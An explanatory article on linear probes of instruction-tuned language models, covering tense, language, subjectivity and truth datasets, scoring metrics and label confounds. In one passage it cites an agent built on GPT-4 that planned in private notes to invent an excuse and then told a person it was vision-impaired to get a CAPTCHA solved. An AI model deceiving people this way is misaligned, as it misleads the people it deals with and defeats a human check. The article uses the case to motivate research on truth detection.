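# Probing instruction-tuned language models with simple labelled sentence tasks

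## What a probe is and why simple sentence tasks are used

Probing is a method for studying what information a language model computes about a text. A researcher collects sentences with known labels, such as past, present or future tense, runs each one through the model and records the numbers the model produces internally. A small classifier, the probe, then learns to predict the label from those numbers alone, while the language model stays fixed. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the numbers contain information about tense in a form the probe can use. Researchers disagree about how much more a good score shows. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) observes that researchers have read a good score as a sign of quality, readability or usability, often without defining these words.

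The labels are often very simple. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) labelled sentences by language, by tense, by whether they state a fact or an opinion, and by whether they are true. The dataset assigns the correct labels: "Een man zingt en speelt gitaar" is Dutch, "They're probably right" is an opinion, "The capital city of Laos is Vienna" is false, and "I will be going to the concert" is future. They used two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), both small by the standards of late 2026. Both are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests after learning to predict text in general.

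### One sentence inside the model

The model first cuts the sentence about the concert into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here they are roughly the seven words and the full stop. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called an activation, for every token position. Llama 3.1 has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so eight tokens produce 256 activations, or about a million numbers. Gemma 2 has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers.

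The probe gets only one of these activations at a time. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activation at "will" cannot depend on "concert", and only the activation at the last position can depend on the whole sentence. Valer and colleagues therefore use the last position, where the model also predicts the next token. The choice of token can matter. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the activation at the closing punctuation mark of true and false statements. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

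Instruction-tuned models are further trained on text laid out as a conversation, with special markers around each turn. Valer and colleagues use the same layout to get a model's answer about a sentence. In the system message, they tell the model that it is a linguistic classifier and must reply with one word, then name the task and the options. The user's turn contains the sentence and a short cue such as "Truthfulness:". After the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers keep only the probabilities of the permitted answers, here "past", "present" and "future", and rescale them to sum to one.

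The activation for the probe comes from a separate run on the sentence without the question. If the question were in the input, the last activation might simply hold the answer the model was about to give. Marks and Tegmark left out any prompt about truth for a similar reason.

### The linear probe and two ways to fit it

Call the activation h. A linear probe has one list of weights w_y for each label y, as long as h itself, and one constant b_y. It multiplies each entry of h by its weight, adds up the products and adds the constant. That gives a score for each label, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

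p(y | h) = exp(w_y · h + b_y) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

If the concert sentence scores 1 for future, 0 for present and −1 for past, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The model's own last step is nearly the same. It multiplies the final activation by one vector for each token in its vocabulary and applies the same softmax. A linear probe replaces those vectors with a few new ones and can do so at any layer. With only two labels, a single list of weights is enough, and the probability of one label is σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

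Logistic regression is the usual way to find the weights. The penalty for each training sentence is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise the average penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.41 if the correct label is future and 2.41 if it is past. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

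The other way needs no search at all. For two labels, average the activations of the true sentences to get μ₊, average those of the false sentences to get μ₋, and use the difference as the weights:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋, p(true | h) = σ(θ · h)

Marks and Tegmark recommend the difference of means because logistic regression can find a good boundary but a misleading direction. Suppose truth varies along one direction in the activations, and an unrelated property, such as sentence length, varies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference from length, which helps it classify but moves the weights away from the direction of truth. In the difference of means, the variation in length averages out as long as true and false sentences are equally long. When the test sentences are of the same kind as the training sentences, Marks and Tegmark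 restore the tilt by multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. This gives σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h), where θ is the difference of means and h is the activation, a much older method called linear discriminant analysis. The formula has no constant because they first centre the activations on their mean. On the larger models they tested, the difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression.

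*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) separates probes that rely on an assumption about the geometry of the activations from logistic regression, which is fitted only to make the observed labels probable. The first group includes class means and the linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin.

A probe has to be scored on sentences it was not trained on. A linear probe for three tenses on Llama 3.1 has 12,291 trainable parameters, and Valer and colleagues have 10,000 tense sentences, so the probe could do well on its training data by fitting chance patterns. They train on 80% of the sentences and test on the other 20%, as Marks and Tegmark also do when training and test sentences come from the same dataset. Researchers who try many layers need a third set for choosing the best one, because choosing it on the test set would inflate its score. A random split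 can be too lenient if it puts closely related examples on both sides. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), one experiment keeps all trials built on the same passage on the same side of the split.

### Scoring a probe

The table below uses invented data for 100 test sentences, sorted by the probability a probe assigns to "future". The probe predicts "future" when that probability is at least 0.5.

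| Correct label | 0.5 or more | 0.2 to 0.5 | Below 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future | 24 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Not future | 12 | 18 | 40 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here (24 + 58)/100 = 0.82. This is only 0.12 higher than the 0.70 from always answering "not future".

Precision and recall are calculated for one label at a time. The probe labels 36 sentences as future, and 24 of them are future, so precision is 0.67. It finds 24 of the 30 future sentences, so recall is 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here and falls towards zero if either one does. The F1 for "not future" is 0.87.

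There are several ways to combine the F1 scores for each label into one figure. Macro-F1 is their plain average, 0.80. Weighted F1 weights each label by its number of sentences, which gives 0.82. Micro-F1 is calculated from the counts pooled across all labels, and it equals accuracy when every sentence has exactly one label.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen future sentence gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen sentence of the other kind, with ties counting half. It does not depend on the 0.5 cut-off. The table gives 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs with one sentence of each kind. If sentences in the same column count as tied, the future sentence has the higher probability in 1,552 pairs and ties in 440, so the AUC is (1,552 + 220)/2,100 = 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5. In practice researchers use the exact probabilities, so ties are rare.

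### Why short sentences with a few labels

Harder tasks are closer to what people want from language models, but they are poorly suited to probing. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a film review: "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but it doesn't need to". A system may correctly label this as subjective without anyone knowing how it did so. A question about the tense of the main verb is easier to interpret. It is also easier to control for confounds, because the researcher can balance sentence length or keep the same verb from appearing in both training and test data.

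The answer also has to be beyond doubt. Marks and Tegmark restrict their main datasets to statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which a model is very likely to get right. If a probe failed on an obscure fact, the model might never have learned that fact, so the failure would reveal little about how the model represents truth.

Simple labelled sentences are easy to produce. A template such as "The city of … is in …" and a list of cities can generate as many statements as a study needs, and Conneau and colleagues used an automatic parser for most of their grammatical labelling. A few hundred examples can be enough, according to earlier work that *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) cites for its own sample sizes. Because the labels are few and short, a researcher can also give the model the same task as a question and score its reply in the same way as the probe's output.

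### Where the method comes from

Belinkov traces probing to 2015, when Köhn and Gupta et al. trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Others soon did the same with translation systems. The name "linear classifier probe" comes from Alain and Bengio, who worked on image recognition. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of a network, trained it without affecting the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. Alain and Bengio explain that later layers cannot add information about the image but can put it into a more convenient form, and a linear probe measures how convenient that form is for a linear classifier.

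Conneau and colleagues introduced the standard sentence tasks for probing in 2018. They studied sentence encoders, networks that compress a sentence into one vector for other programs to use. Their ten tasks included predicting a sentence's length, its tense, and whether its two clauses had been swapped. Each task had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 each for validation and testing, with equal numbers for every label. Logistic regression, a linear probe, could recover most of the information in the vectors. Small multi-layer classifiers did a little better, but for a good encoder trained on English–French translation, the gap exceeded three points only on the tasks that arguably needed the finest linguistic knowledge.

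In the same year, Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018) ran all ten tasks on eleven kinds of sentence vector in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*. In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) applied nine of them to every layer of BERT, a language model that predates chat models.

### When the model can also answer

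A sentence encoder from 2018 returned only a vector, so researchers needed a classifier to find out from it what tense a sentence was in. An instruction-tuned model can also answer the question directly if it is asked in a suitable form. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reran its test on 21 such models with each passage rewritten as a question in that model's own template, because plain text completion might have put them at a disadvantage. Each sentence now has a correct label, a label from the probe and an answer from the model, and the three can differ.

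Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, compared all three on a harder task, predicting how strongly a reader stresses each word of a sentence on a three-level scale. A linear probe on the language model Qwen3.8 27B was right for 66.7% of the words. When asked, the same model was right for 58.6% without examples and 62.0% with 500 example sentences in the prompt, which is still 4.7 points below the probe. The probe trained on far more labelled data and may have learned some of the task from it. But some of its advantage does come from what the model's later layers compute, because the same probe on the input layer, where each word's vector ignores its context, was right for only 62.9%. Recalibrating the model's answers on labelled data raised their accuracy by just 0.3 points, so the gap is not merely due to the model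 using the scale differently.

Much larger gaps between probing and prompting deserve suspicion. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 models rank passages by how closely they matched another passage in rhetorical form. On a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, probes scored 0.93 and the prompted models about 0.18. However, ranking the passages by their distance in the text alone scored 0.98, and the researchers had shuffled the candidates in the prompt to remove that clue. On a second task, matching stories with the same underlying plot, probing and prompting both scored about 0.35. Two stronger commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 0.82 on the stories and 0.90 or more on the rhetoric when prompted.

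So for easy labels and strong models, asking the model is often enough, but probes have some practical advantages. They run much faster than prompting when the activations are already stored, according to the timings in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, and a researcher can fit one at each layer to see where in the model a label becomes readable. They are also useful when the model's answer is in doubt. Marks and Tegmark cite an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to be vision-impaired, after writing in its private notes that it should make up an excuse.

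## Language, tense and subjectivity: what the labels mean

A probe learns whatever rule connects sentences to labels in its training data, which may not be the rule the task is named after. A good score on a tense task could mean that the activation encodes when an event happens, the form of a verb, or only whether the word "will" appears. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing how people chose and labelled the sentences.

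### Language

The label here is the language of the sentence. Valer and colleagues took their sentences from Hugging Face's *Language Identification dataset*, which Luca Papariello built during a community event in November 2021. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and datasets.) The dataset has 90,000 texts in 20 languages. Each language has 3,500 texts for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, so a random guess is right 5% of the time.

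Valer and colleagues used 9,542 of these texts. Each language makes up between 3.9% and 5.2% of their sample, or roughly 370 to 500 sentences. These numbers would make sense if they started with one of the 10,000-text parts and applied their 250-character limit, which would remove more texts in some languages than in others.

Many of the 20 languages can be identified by their script. Greek, Thai and Hindi each have a script that no other language in the set uses, and Japanese has syllabic characters that distinguish it from Chinese. Russian shares its alphabet only with Bulgarian, and Arabic only with Urdu. The other eleven languages use the Latin alphabet, but most have distinctive letters or very common short words. In "Een man zingt en speelt gitaar", for example, the words "een" and "en" point to Dutch.

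Software can use these cues without understanding meaning. *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification* (van der Goot, 2025) compares five systems, including a 1994 method that lists the 400 most frequent sequences of one to five characters in each language. The method makes the same kind of list for a new text and picks the language with the most similar ranking. A language probe may need even less information, because Valer and colleagues read the activation at the last position of the sentence, and the full stop differs between some languages. Hindi uses a vertical bar, and Chinese and Japanese use a small circle. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood anything about the sentence.

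The kind of text is a less obvious cue. Papariello drew on three existing collections: Amazon product reviews, sentence pairs for testing logical inference (XNLI), and machine-translated sentence pairs for testing similarity of meaning (STSb Multi MT). The dataset's page doesn't list which language came from which collection, so the table below is only an inference from the languages in which each collection is normally distributed. It accounts for all 20 languages.

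| Possible source | Languages |
|---|---|
| Amazon reviews only | Japanese |
| STSb Multi MT only | Dutch, Italian, Polish, Portuguese |
| XNLI only | Arabic, Bulgarian, Greek, Hindi, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu, Vietnamese |
| XNLI or STSb Multi MT | Russian |
| Any of the three | Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish |

If this is right, fourteen of the languages have a single source, and language is confounded with text type. A probe could recognise Japanese partly because the sentence is a product review, and Dutch partly because it describes a simple scene. Consistent with this, the sample French text on the dataset's page, "Conforme à la description, produit pratique", is plainly a review, and the Dutch sentence about a man singing and playing the guitar reads like a video caption. The characters are such a strong cue that a probe may hardly need text type, but a test set with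 the same sources cannot show whether the probe uses text type.

A better test would use a different kind of text from the training data. According to van der Goot, language identification is hardest on such text. The number of languages and the variety of scripts and language families have only small effects by comparison. In one experiment, the 128 candidate languages came either from sixteen families, with eight languages each, or from a single family. Accuracy was only slightly lower with the single family.

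Short texts are a bigger problem. In the same study, 100 characters per text worked about as well as 1,000 in most set-ups, but with 10 characters even the strongest system performed poorly. Some short sentences have no single correct label. "Maria canta" ("Maria sings") is correct in both Italian and Portuguese, and the Spanish version differs only by an accent on the name. Papariello's set includes all three languages. If it contains such a sentence, the label records which file the sentence came from, which neither a person nor a probe could work out from the words. Valer and colleagues removed long sentences but mention no minimum length.

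Mixed-language text raises a different difficulty, because the task allows only one label per sentence. Someone who writes "See you at the stazione" is using two languages, and a dataset has to adopt a convention or leave the sentence out. Van der Goot leaves such texts out. On the web they are hard to avoid, as are lists, names and playful spelling. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) is a benchmark of web text in 109 languages, which members of language communities and other volunteers labelled by hand. (Common Crawl is a foundation that archives web pages.) Its announcement gives several examples of mistakes by existing software:

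- An English reference to an article on the names of Nigerian states, by an author with a Nigerian name, came out as Dagbani, a language of Ghana.
- A list of French headings for rating holiday accommodation came out as Maltese.
- A French blog greeting in alternating capital and small letters came out as not being language at all.

A fine-tuned model reaches 99.6% accuracy on Papariello's test set. These examples suggest that the figure owes a good deal to the clean text.

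### Tense

Tense can refer to the form of the verb or to the time of the event. The two agree in "I will be going to the concert", but "The train leaves tomorrow" uses a present-tense verb for a future departure. A tense dataset needs a rule for labelling such sentences.

Valer and colleagues took their tense sentences from *EnglishTense* (2025), a dataset by Ayman, Rahman and Islam. The current version has 13,316 English sentences: 4,844 future (36%), 4,621 present (35%) and 3,851 past (29%). Valer and colleagues used 10,000 sentences, of which 34% are future, 37% present and 29% past. The differences in proportions are small but too large for a random sample of the current version, so they may have used the first version, from 2024.

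The dataset's page describes the sentences as "meticulously categorized" but does not explain how. It does not state where the sentences came from, who labelled them, how many people saw each one, how often they agreed, or whether they went by verb form or by time. Readers therefore can't tell whether "The train leaves tomorrow" would be labelled present or future. Valer and colleagues ask their models for the "grammatical tense" of the sentence, which suggests the verb form. A model that answered "present" would then be following its instructions, but its answer might not match the dataset's label.

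Sentences with the future label are often easy to identify from a few words. English verbs have no future ending, so speakers usually mark the future with words such as "will" or "going to". Searching for these words would probably find most of the future sentences in a dataset like this, but it would make some mistakes. "That will be the postman", said when the doorbell rings, is a guess about the present, and "She changed her will" is about the past. A probe could therefore score well on future sentences just by detecting from the activation that "will" occurred. Running the keyword search on the test sentences and comparing its score with the probe's would show how much of the task the search solves.

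Conneau and colleagues dealt with this kind of problem in 2018 by choosing a narrower task. They used an automatic parser to label sentences from books as either present or past, based on the form of the main verb. They also put each main-verb form in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising that "announced" means past.

This did not remove every cue. A simple classifier that used only which words a sentence contained still got 77.7% right, against 50% for guessing, because verbs in an English sentence tend to share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs, so the classifier could use those instead. The words it associated most strongly with the past were past-tense verbs, such as "sensed" and "lied". Sentence length alone gave 56.5% accuracy. A modern language model can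 also use word endings, because it often splits words into pieces, and the ending "-ed" can appear in both training and test sentences.

The automatic labels had errors too. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences and found that the parser had labelled 85% of them correctly.

The 2018 method does not work for the future tense. Researchers can keep "announced" out of the test set because there are thousands of other past-tense verbs, but they cannot exclude "will" without losing most of the future sentences. Valer and colleagues describe only an 80/20 split of the sentences, with no separation of verb forms.

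A more recent corpus labels sentences by time instead of form. For *BiST*, Al Shafi, Argha and colleagues (2026) collected 17,465 English and 13,069 Bangla sentences from Wikipedia and from everyday conversations they wrote themselves. Three annotators labelled each sentence by the time its main clause mainly refers to. The majority label was used, and the annotators discussed any sentence on which all three differed. The table applies the two datasets' written rules to some difficult sentences.

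| Sentence | Conneau and colleagues | Al Shafi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The train leaves tomorrow. | Present | Future |
| She said that she will come. | Past | Past |
| I will call you when I arrive. | Outside the task | Future |
| He missed the bus, but he will be here soon. | Depends on the parser's choice of main verb | Two main clauses, so the annotators must choose |

Sentences like the one in the last row are not rare. About 35% of the sentences in BiST have two or more main clauses, although in most of them the clauses probably share a tense. For instance, one of the corpus's own examples, about visiting a museum and taking pictures, has "will" in both clauses.

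Al Shafi and colleagues measured how well the annotators agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (A − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Here A is the share of pairs of annotators who gave a sentence the same label, and A_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa for tense was 0.88. The corpus is 58% present, 24% future and 19% past, so annotators labelling at random in those proportions would agree 42% of the time, and a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to agreement on about 93% of sentences. This is good evidence that people can apply the rule consistently, at least in a corpus with many simple sentences. The surface cues remain, however, and Al Shafi and colleagues point to auxiliary verbs and time words as typical of particular tenses.

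### Subjectivity

The sentences for the fact-or-opinion task come from CheckThat!, an annual competition for software that helps with fact-checking. Entrants classify sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. The guidelines come from *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (2023), in which Antici, Galassi and colleagues wanted to separate sentences that need further processing from those a program can extract information from directly.

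Under the guidelines, a sentence is subjective if personal feelings, tastes or opinions influence it. Any one of the following is enough:

- an explicit opinion of the author, including speculation that draws a conclusion and rhetorical questions
- sarcasm or irony
- a call for something to happen
- insulting or belittling language
- exaggeration or another figure of speech that conveys the author's opinion

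"The West should arm Ukraine faster" is easy to label as subjective because it openly calls for action, while a plain report that Putin has repeated a threat is easy to label as objective.

Many other sentences are harder because the guidelines depart from everyday usage. They count an opinion as objective if it belongs to someone other than the author. "Frank Drake believed that the universe had to contain other intelligent beings" is objective because the sentence only reports what Drake believed. Direct quotations from other people are also objective, however heated, as are proverbs and well-known nicknames.

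Sentences about the writer's own emotions are also objective, unless they convey an opinion on something else. Antici and colleagues reason that writers are reliable sources on their own feelings, so "I was definitely surprised at how emotional I felt watching the service" is objective. But a sentence that begins "It is a sad truth that many of the villages" and goes on to say that they are dying is subjective, because the sadness is part of a claim about the villages. Questions can be subjective or objective. "Do they really think other nations sprouted up out of the ground?" is subjective, while "Do car manufacturers know how far their EVs will really go?" is objective because it doesn't imply an answer.

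Valer and colleagues prompt the model to identify whether a sentence is "a fact or an opinion", a distinction that does not always match these rules. Both give the same answer for "They're probably right", but most people would call a quoted opinion an opinion, while its correct label is objective. An objective sentence does not have to be true either, so "fact" is a poor name for the label. This mismatch may be one reason why neither model's answers beat the majority-class baseline on this task.

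The rules also create surface cues. Quotation marks suggest that a sentence is objective, while "should", "probably" and a sarcastic question suggest that it is subjective. But single words predict subjectivity less well than they predict tense. On Antici and colleagues' English test set, a logistic regression on word frequencies had a macro-F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for always predicting the more frequent label in the training data and 0.75 for a fine-tuned language model. TextBlob, a program that scores subjectivity from a word list, agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance.

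The topic could be another cue, because some articles contain far more opinions than others. Antici and colleagues kept all sentences from each article in the same part of the data so that a classifier could not do better by recognising the article. The 80/20 split by Valer and colleagues may place sentences from the same article in both parts.

#### How far annotators agree

Antici and colleagues tested the guidelines twice before labelling their corpus. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In the first trial, on 270 sentences, alpha was 0.40. In the second, on 70 sentences, half of the annotators could see the surrounding article and half saw only the sentence. Agreement was lower with context (0.38) than without it (0.53), because annotators who saw an ambiguous sentence next to clearly subjective ones tended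 to call it subjective too. For the final corpus, annotators therefore judged each sentence in isolation, and the probe is also given each sentence without context.

For the final corpus of 1,049 sentences, two people labelled each sentence separately and then discussed the unclear ones. Agreement was 0.51 before the discussion and 0.83 after it. The annotators could usually settle their differences by discussion, but the second figure does not measure independent agreement. A third person decided the remaining 89 sentences, labelling 70 as subjective and 19 as objective. That person therefore decided 17% of all subjective sentences and 3% of the objective ones.

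Sahitaj, Li and colleagues (2025), in *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, looked at 20 disputed sentences from the competition's English data. Many were about immigration, race or the media and used loaded terms such as "Treason Lobby" in otherwise ordinary statements. Others were ironic, like "What could possibly go wrong?", which contains no opinion word. Whether such a sentence seems neutral can depend on the annotator's politics.

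The 2025 competition extended the task to nine languages. The table is based on *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025). The agreement figures in the table mix several versions of kappa with Krippendorff's alpha, so small differences between languages mean little.

| Language | Subjective, training set | Subjective, 2025 test set | Agreement | Best macro-F1 |
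|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 43% | 30% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Bulgarian | 45% | no test set | not reported | none |
| English | 36% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| German | 39% | 34% | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Italian | 24% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Greek | no training set | 17% | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Polish | no training set | 49% | one annotator | 0.69 |
| Romanian | no training set | 25% | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Ukrainian | no training set | 26% | one annotator | 0.64 |

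Annotators agree much less on subjectivity than on tense. The 0.43 for English means that two annotators gave the same label to roughly 77% of sentences, when chance alone would produce 59%. Practice did not necessarily help, as the same three people labelled the German test sets in 2024 and 2025 and their agreement fell from 0.70 to 0.55. They then discussed every disputed sentence until they agreed.

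Romanian has the lowest annotator agreement but one of the highest scores, so the best scores do not simply follow agreement. The researchers sampled 300 Romanian sentences, but only 206 are in the test set. If the missing 94 are the ones on which the two annotators disagreed, the remaining sentences are the easy ones, which may explain the high score.

Not every label follows the guidelines. Ruggeri and colleagues give a sample sentence in Ukrainian reporting that a vice-chancellor thinks European regulation is not up to the task. It should be labelled objective because it reports another person's opinion, but it is labelled subjective. Ukrainian had only one annotator, so no second annotator could disagree with the label.

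Most of the top systems were fine-tuned language models, sometimes combined with other features or larger models. For the winning Italian system, however, Sahitaj and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini the full written rules and asked it to apply them, without training it on the Italian sentences. This suggests that a model can do fairly well on these labels if the prompt explains what they mean.

#### How the language can hint at the label

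Valer and colleagues pool five languages in their subjectivity data: Arabic (37%), German (23%), English and Italian (14% each) and Bulgarian (12%). This confounds language with subjectivity, because 45% of the Bulgarian sentences in the competition's training data are subjective but only 24% of the Italian ones. A probe that can tell the two languages apart can lower the probability of "subjective" for every Italian sentence, whatever it is about. A linear probe can do this easily, because it only has to add the evidence about language to its other evidence.

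The language of a sentence is, by itself, a weak hint about whether the sentence is subjective. A classifier based only on language, ranking sentences by the share of subjective ones in each language, would have an AUC of about 0.59 on the five training sets combined, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its accuracy would be no better than the majority-class baseline, because most sentences in each language are objective and it would label every sentence "objective". The hint could still affect how sentences that are otherwise unclear are classified.

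The two sources differ on the exact size. Sahitaj and colleagues' training set figures match those of Ruggeri and colleagues in four languages and differ slightly for Bulgarian. The development set figures differ more, and one of the two papers has the English counts for subjective and objective sentences swapped.

The differences between languages come at least partly from how researchers collected the sentences. For Arabic, they searched news outlets for opinionated articles and added 221 of them. In the 2025 test sets, Italian has the highest share of subjective sentences among the four languages that also have training data, and Arabic's share drops from 43% to 30%. A probe that had learned to treat Italian as a sign of objectivity would make errors on those test sets.

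Valer and colleagues report the share of each language in their sample but not the share of subjective sentences within each, so we don't know how strongly a sentence's language hints at whether it is subjective in their data. Researchers could measure this by training a classifier on the language label alone. They could also remove the hint by fitting and scoring a separate probe for each language, or by taking equal numbers of subjective and objective sentences from each one.

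## Truth judgement: true and false statements as a test

A reader can tell a sentence's tense from its words alone, but judging whether the sentence is true also requires knowledge of the world, both for a reader and for a language model. True statements also tend to share other features, so a probe that separates them from false ones may be detecting one of those features instead of truth.

### Four properties a truth probe might read

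The statement "Paris is in France" is true, a language model will treat it as true, and people commonly believe it. It is also likely text, meaning that the model assigns fairly high probabilities to its words, given the words before them. A probe that works only on statements like this could be detecting any of these four properties. Each sentence in the table separates two of them.

| Properties | Sentence | How they come apart |
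|---|---|---|
| True, and taken to be true by the model | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | It is true, but a small model may fail to work it out. |
| True, and likely text | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | It is true, but people rarely write it. |
| True, and commonly believed | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | It is false, but many people believe it. |
| Taken to be true by the model, and likely text | The Moon is made of green cheese. | The last word is easy to predict, but most models will call the statement false. |
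| Taken to be true by the model, and commonly believed | Humans use only 10% of their brains. | Many people believe it, but a model that has read the corrections may reject it. |
| Likely text, and commonly believed | Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one. | Everyone believes it, but as text it is hardly more likely than the reverse. |

What the model takes to be true is the hardest of these to establish. The model's answer is some evidence, but it depends on how the researcher asks. A probe's output is also indirect evidence, because researchers train the probe to reproduce the correct labels. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what he believes.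 Similarly, a probe can turn information in the activation into correct labels even if the model does not use that information as a judgement of truth.

### The Marks and Tegmark datasets

Marks and Tegmark built a collection of statements that later researchers have often reused. Most come from templates. For the cities dataset, they took 748 cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and wrote one true and one false statement about each. They sampled the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that a country such as "China" would not hint at the label. For the Spanish dataset, Marks, who speaks Spanish, manually removed words with several good translations. They wanted only uncontroversial statements, which is difficult even with city locations. For example, they labelled "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as true, but Russia has claimed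 Sevastopol since 2014.

Two of the datasets insert "not" into every statement, which usually reverses the label. Two others join pairs of city statements with "both … and" or "either … or". In the "both" dataset, each part is true with probability 1/√2 (about 71%), so that the whole statement is true half of the time. The last three datasets in the table below adapt more varied and sometimes ambiguous statements from other researchers.

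The table also shows how well the wording alone predicts the labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the words and short character sequences in each statement, without using a language model. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Dataset | Statements | Example | Correct label | Accuracy from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False | 0.46 |
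| Negated cities | 1,496 | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | True | 0.45 |
| Spanish words | 354 | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | False | 0.65 |
| Negated Spanish words | 354 | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | True | 0.49 |
| Larger than | 1,980 | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | True | 0.99 |
| Smaller than | 1,980 | Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four. | False | 0.97 |
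| Both … and | 1,500 | Two city statements | True if both are | 0.56 |
| Either … or | 1,500 | Two city statements | True if at least one is | 0.53 |
| Companies | 1,200 | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. | True | 0.53 |
| Common claims | 4,450 | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. | True | 0.62 |
| Counterfact | 31,960 | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. | True | 0.53 |

Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, except the multiples of ten. The dataset contains all 1,980 ordered pairs of these 45 numbers (45 × 44). A statement that begins with "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, so a classifier can learn from the training labels how high each number word ranks, both when it comes first and when it comes last. A probe score of 99% on held-out statements from this dataset is therefore very weak evidence about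 the model. In the city statements, by contrast, the wording doesn't help a classifier that has no knowledge of geography, so a high score must draw on something the model has learned.

A twelfth dataset separates truth from likelihood. It contains 10,000 passages that LLaMA-13B, a model from 2023, generated without a prompt. Each ends with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The passages are fragments of texts such as market reports and programming questions, so they are neither true nor false. A probe trained on them learns to recognise likely text, and Marks and Tegmark could test how well it classifies true and false statements.

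### Transfer between datasets

A probe that detects truth should also work on statements about a different subject. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on the others, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Garg trained and tested the wording-only classifiers on four of the same dataset combinations. The table gives accuracies, with the difference of means as the probe.

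| Training data | Test data | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The most striking result is in the top row, where the probe is right 97% of the time even though the wording classifier falls to chance. Statements about which number is larger have almost nothing in common with statements about what Spanish words mean, so it is hard to think of a surface cue that could explain the probe's accuracy.

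The bottom row shows nearly the opposite result. A classifier that labels statements true when the first number is larger gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, and the probe on the 13B model does almost as badly. The probe seems to have learned to detect the relative size of the two numbers instead of the truth of the statement. Training on both datasets prevents this, because a larger first number then goes with "true" in one half of the data and "false" in the other.

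Marks and Tegmark explain the pattern by supposing that the model represents truth along one direction and other properties along others. Some of these properties, such as a close association between a city and a country, correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another, so a probe trained on a single dataset picks up a mixture of truth and these properties. The transfer from numbers to Spanish is hard to reconcile with the two alternatives they considered: that the model has only such correlated properties and no truth direction, or that it has a separate truth direction for each type of statement. Probes transferred better on larger models on average, although a probe trained only on cities did worse on the 70B model than on the 13B model when tested on negated city statements.

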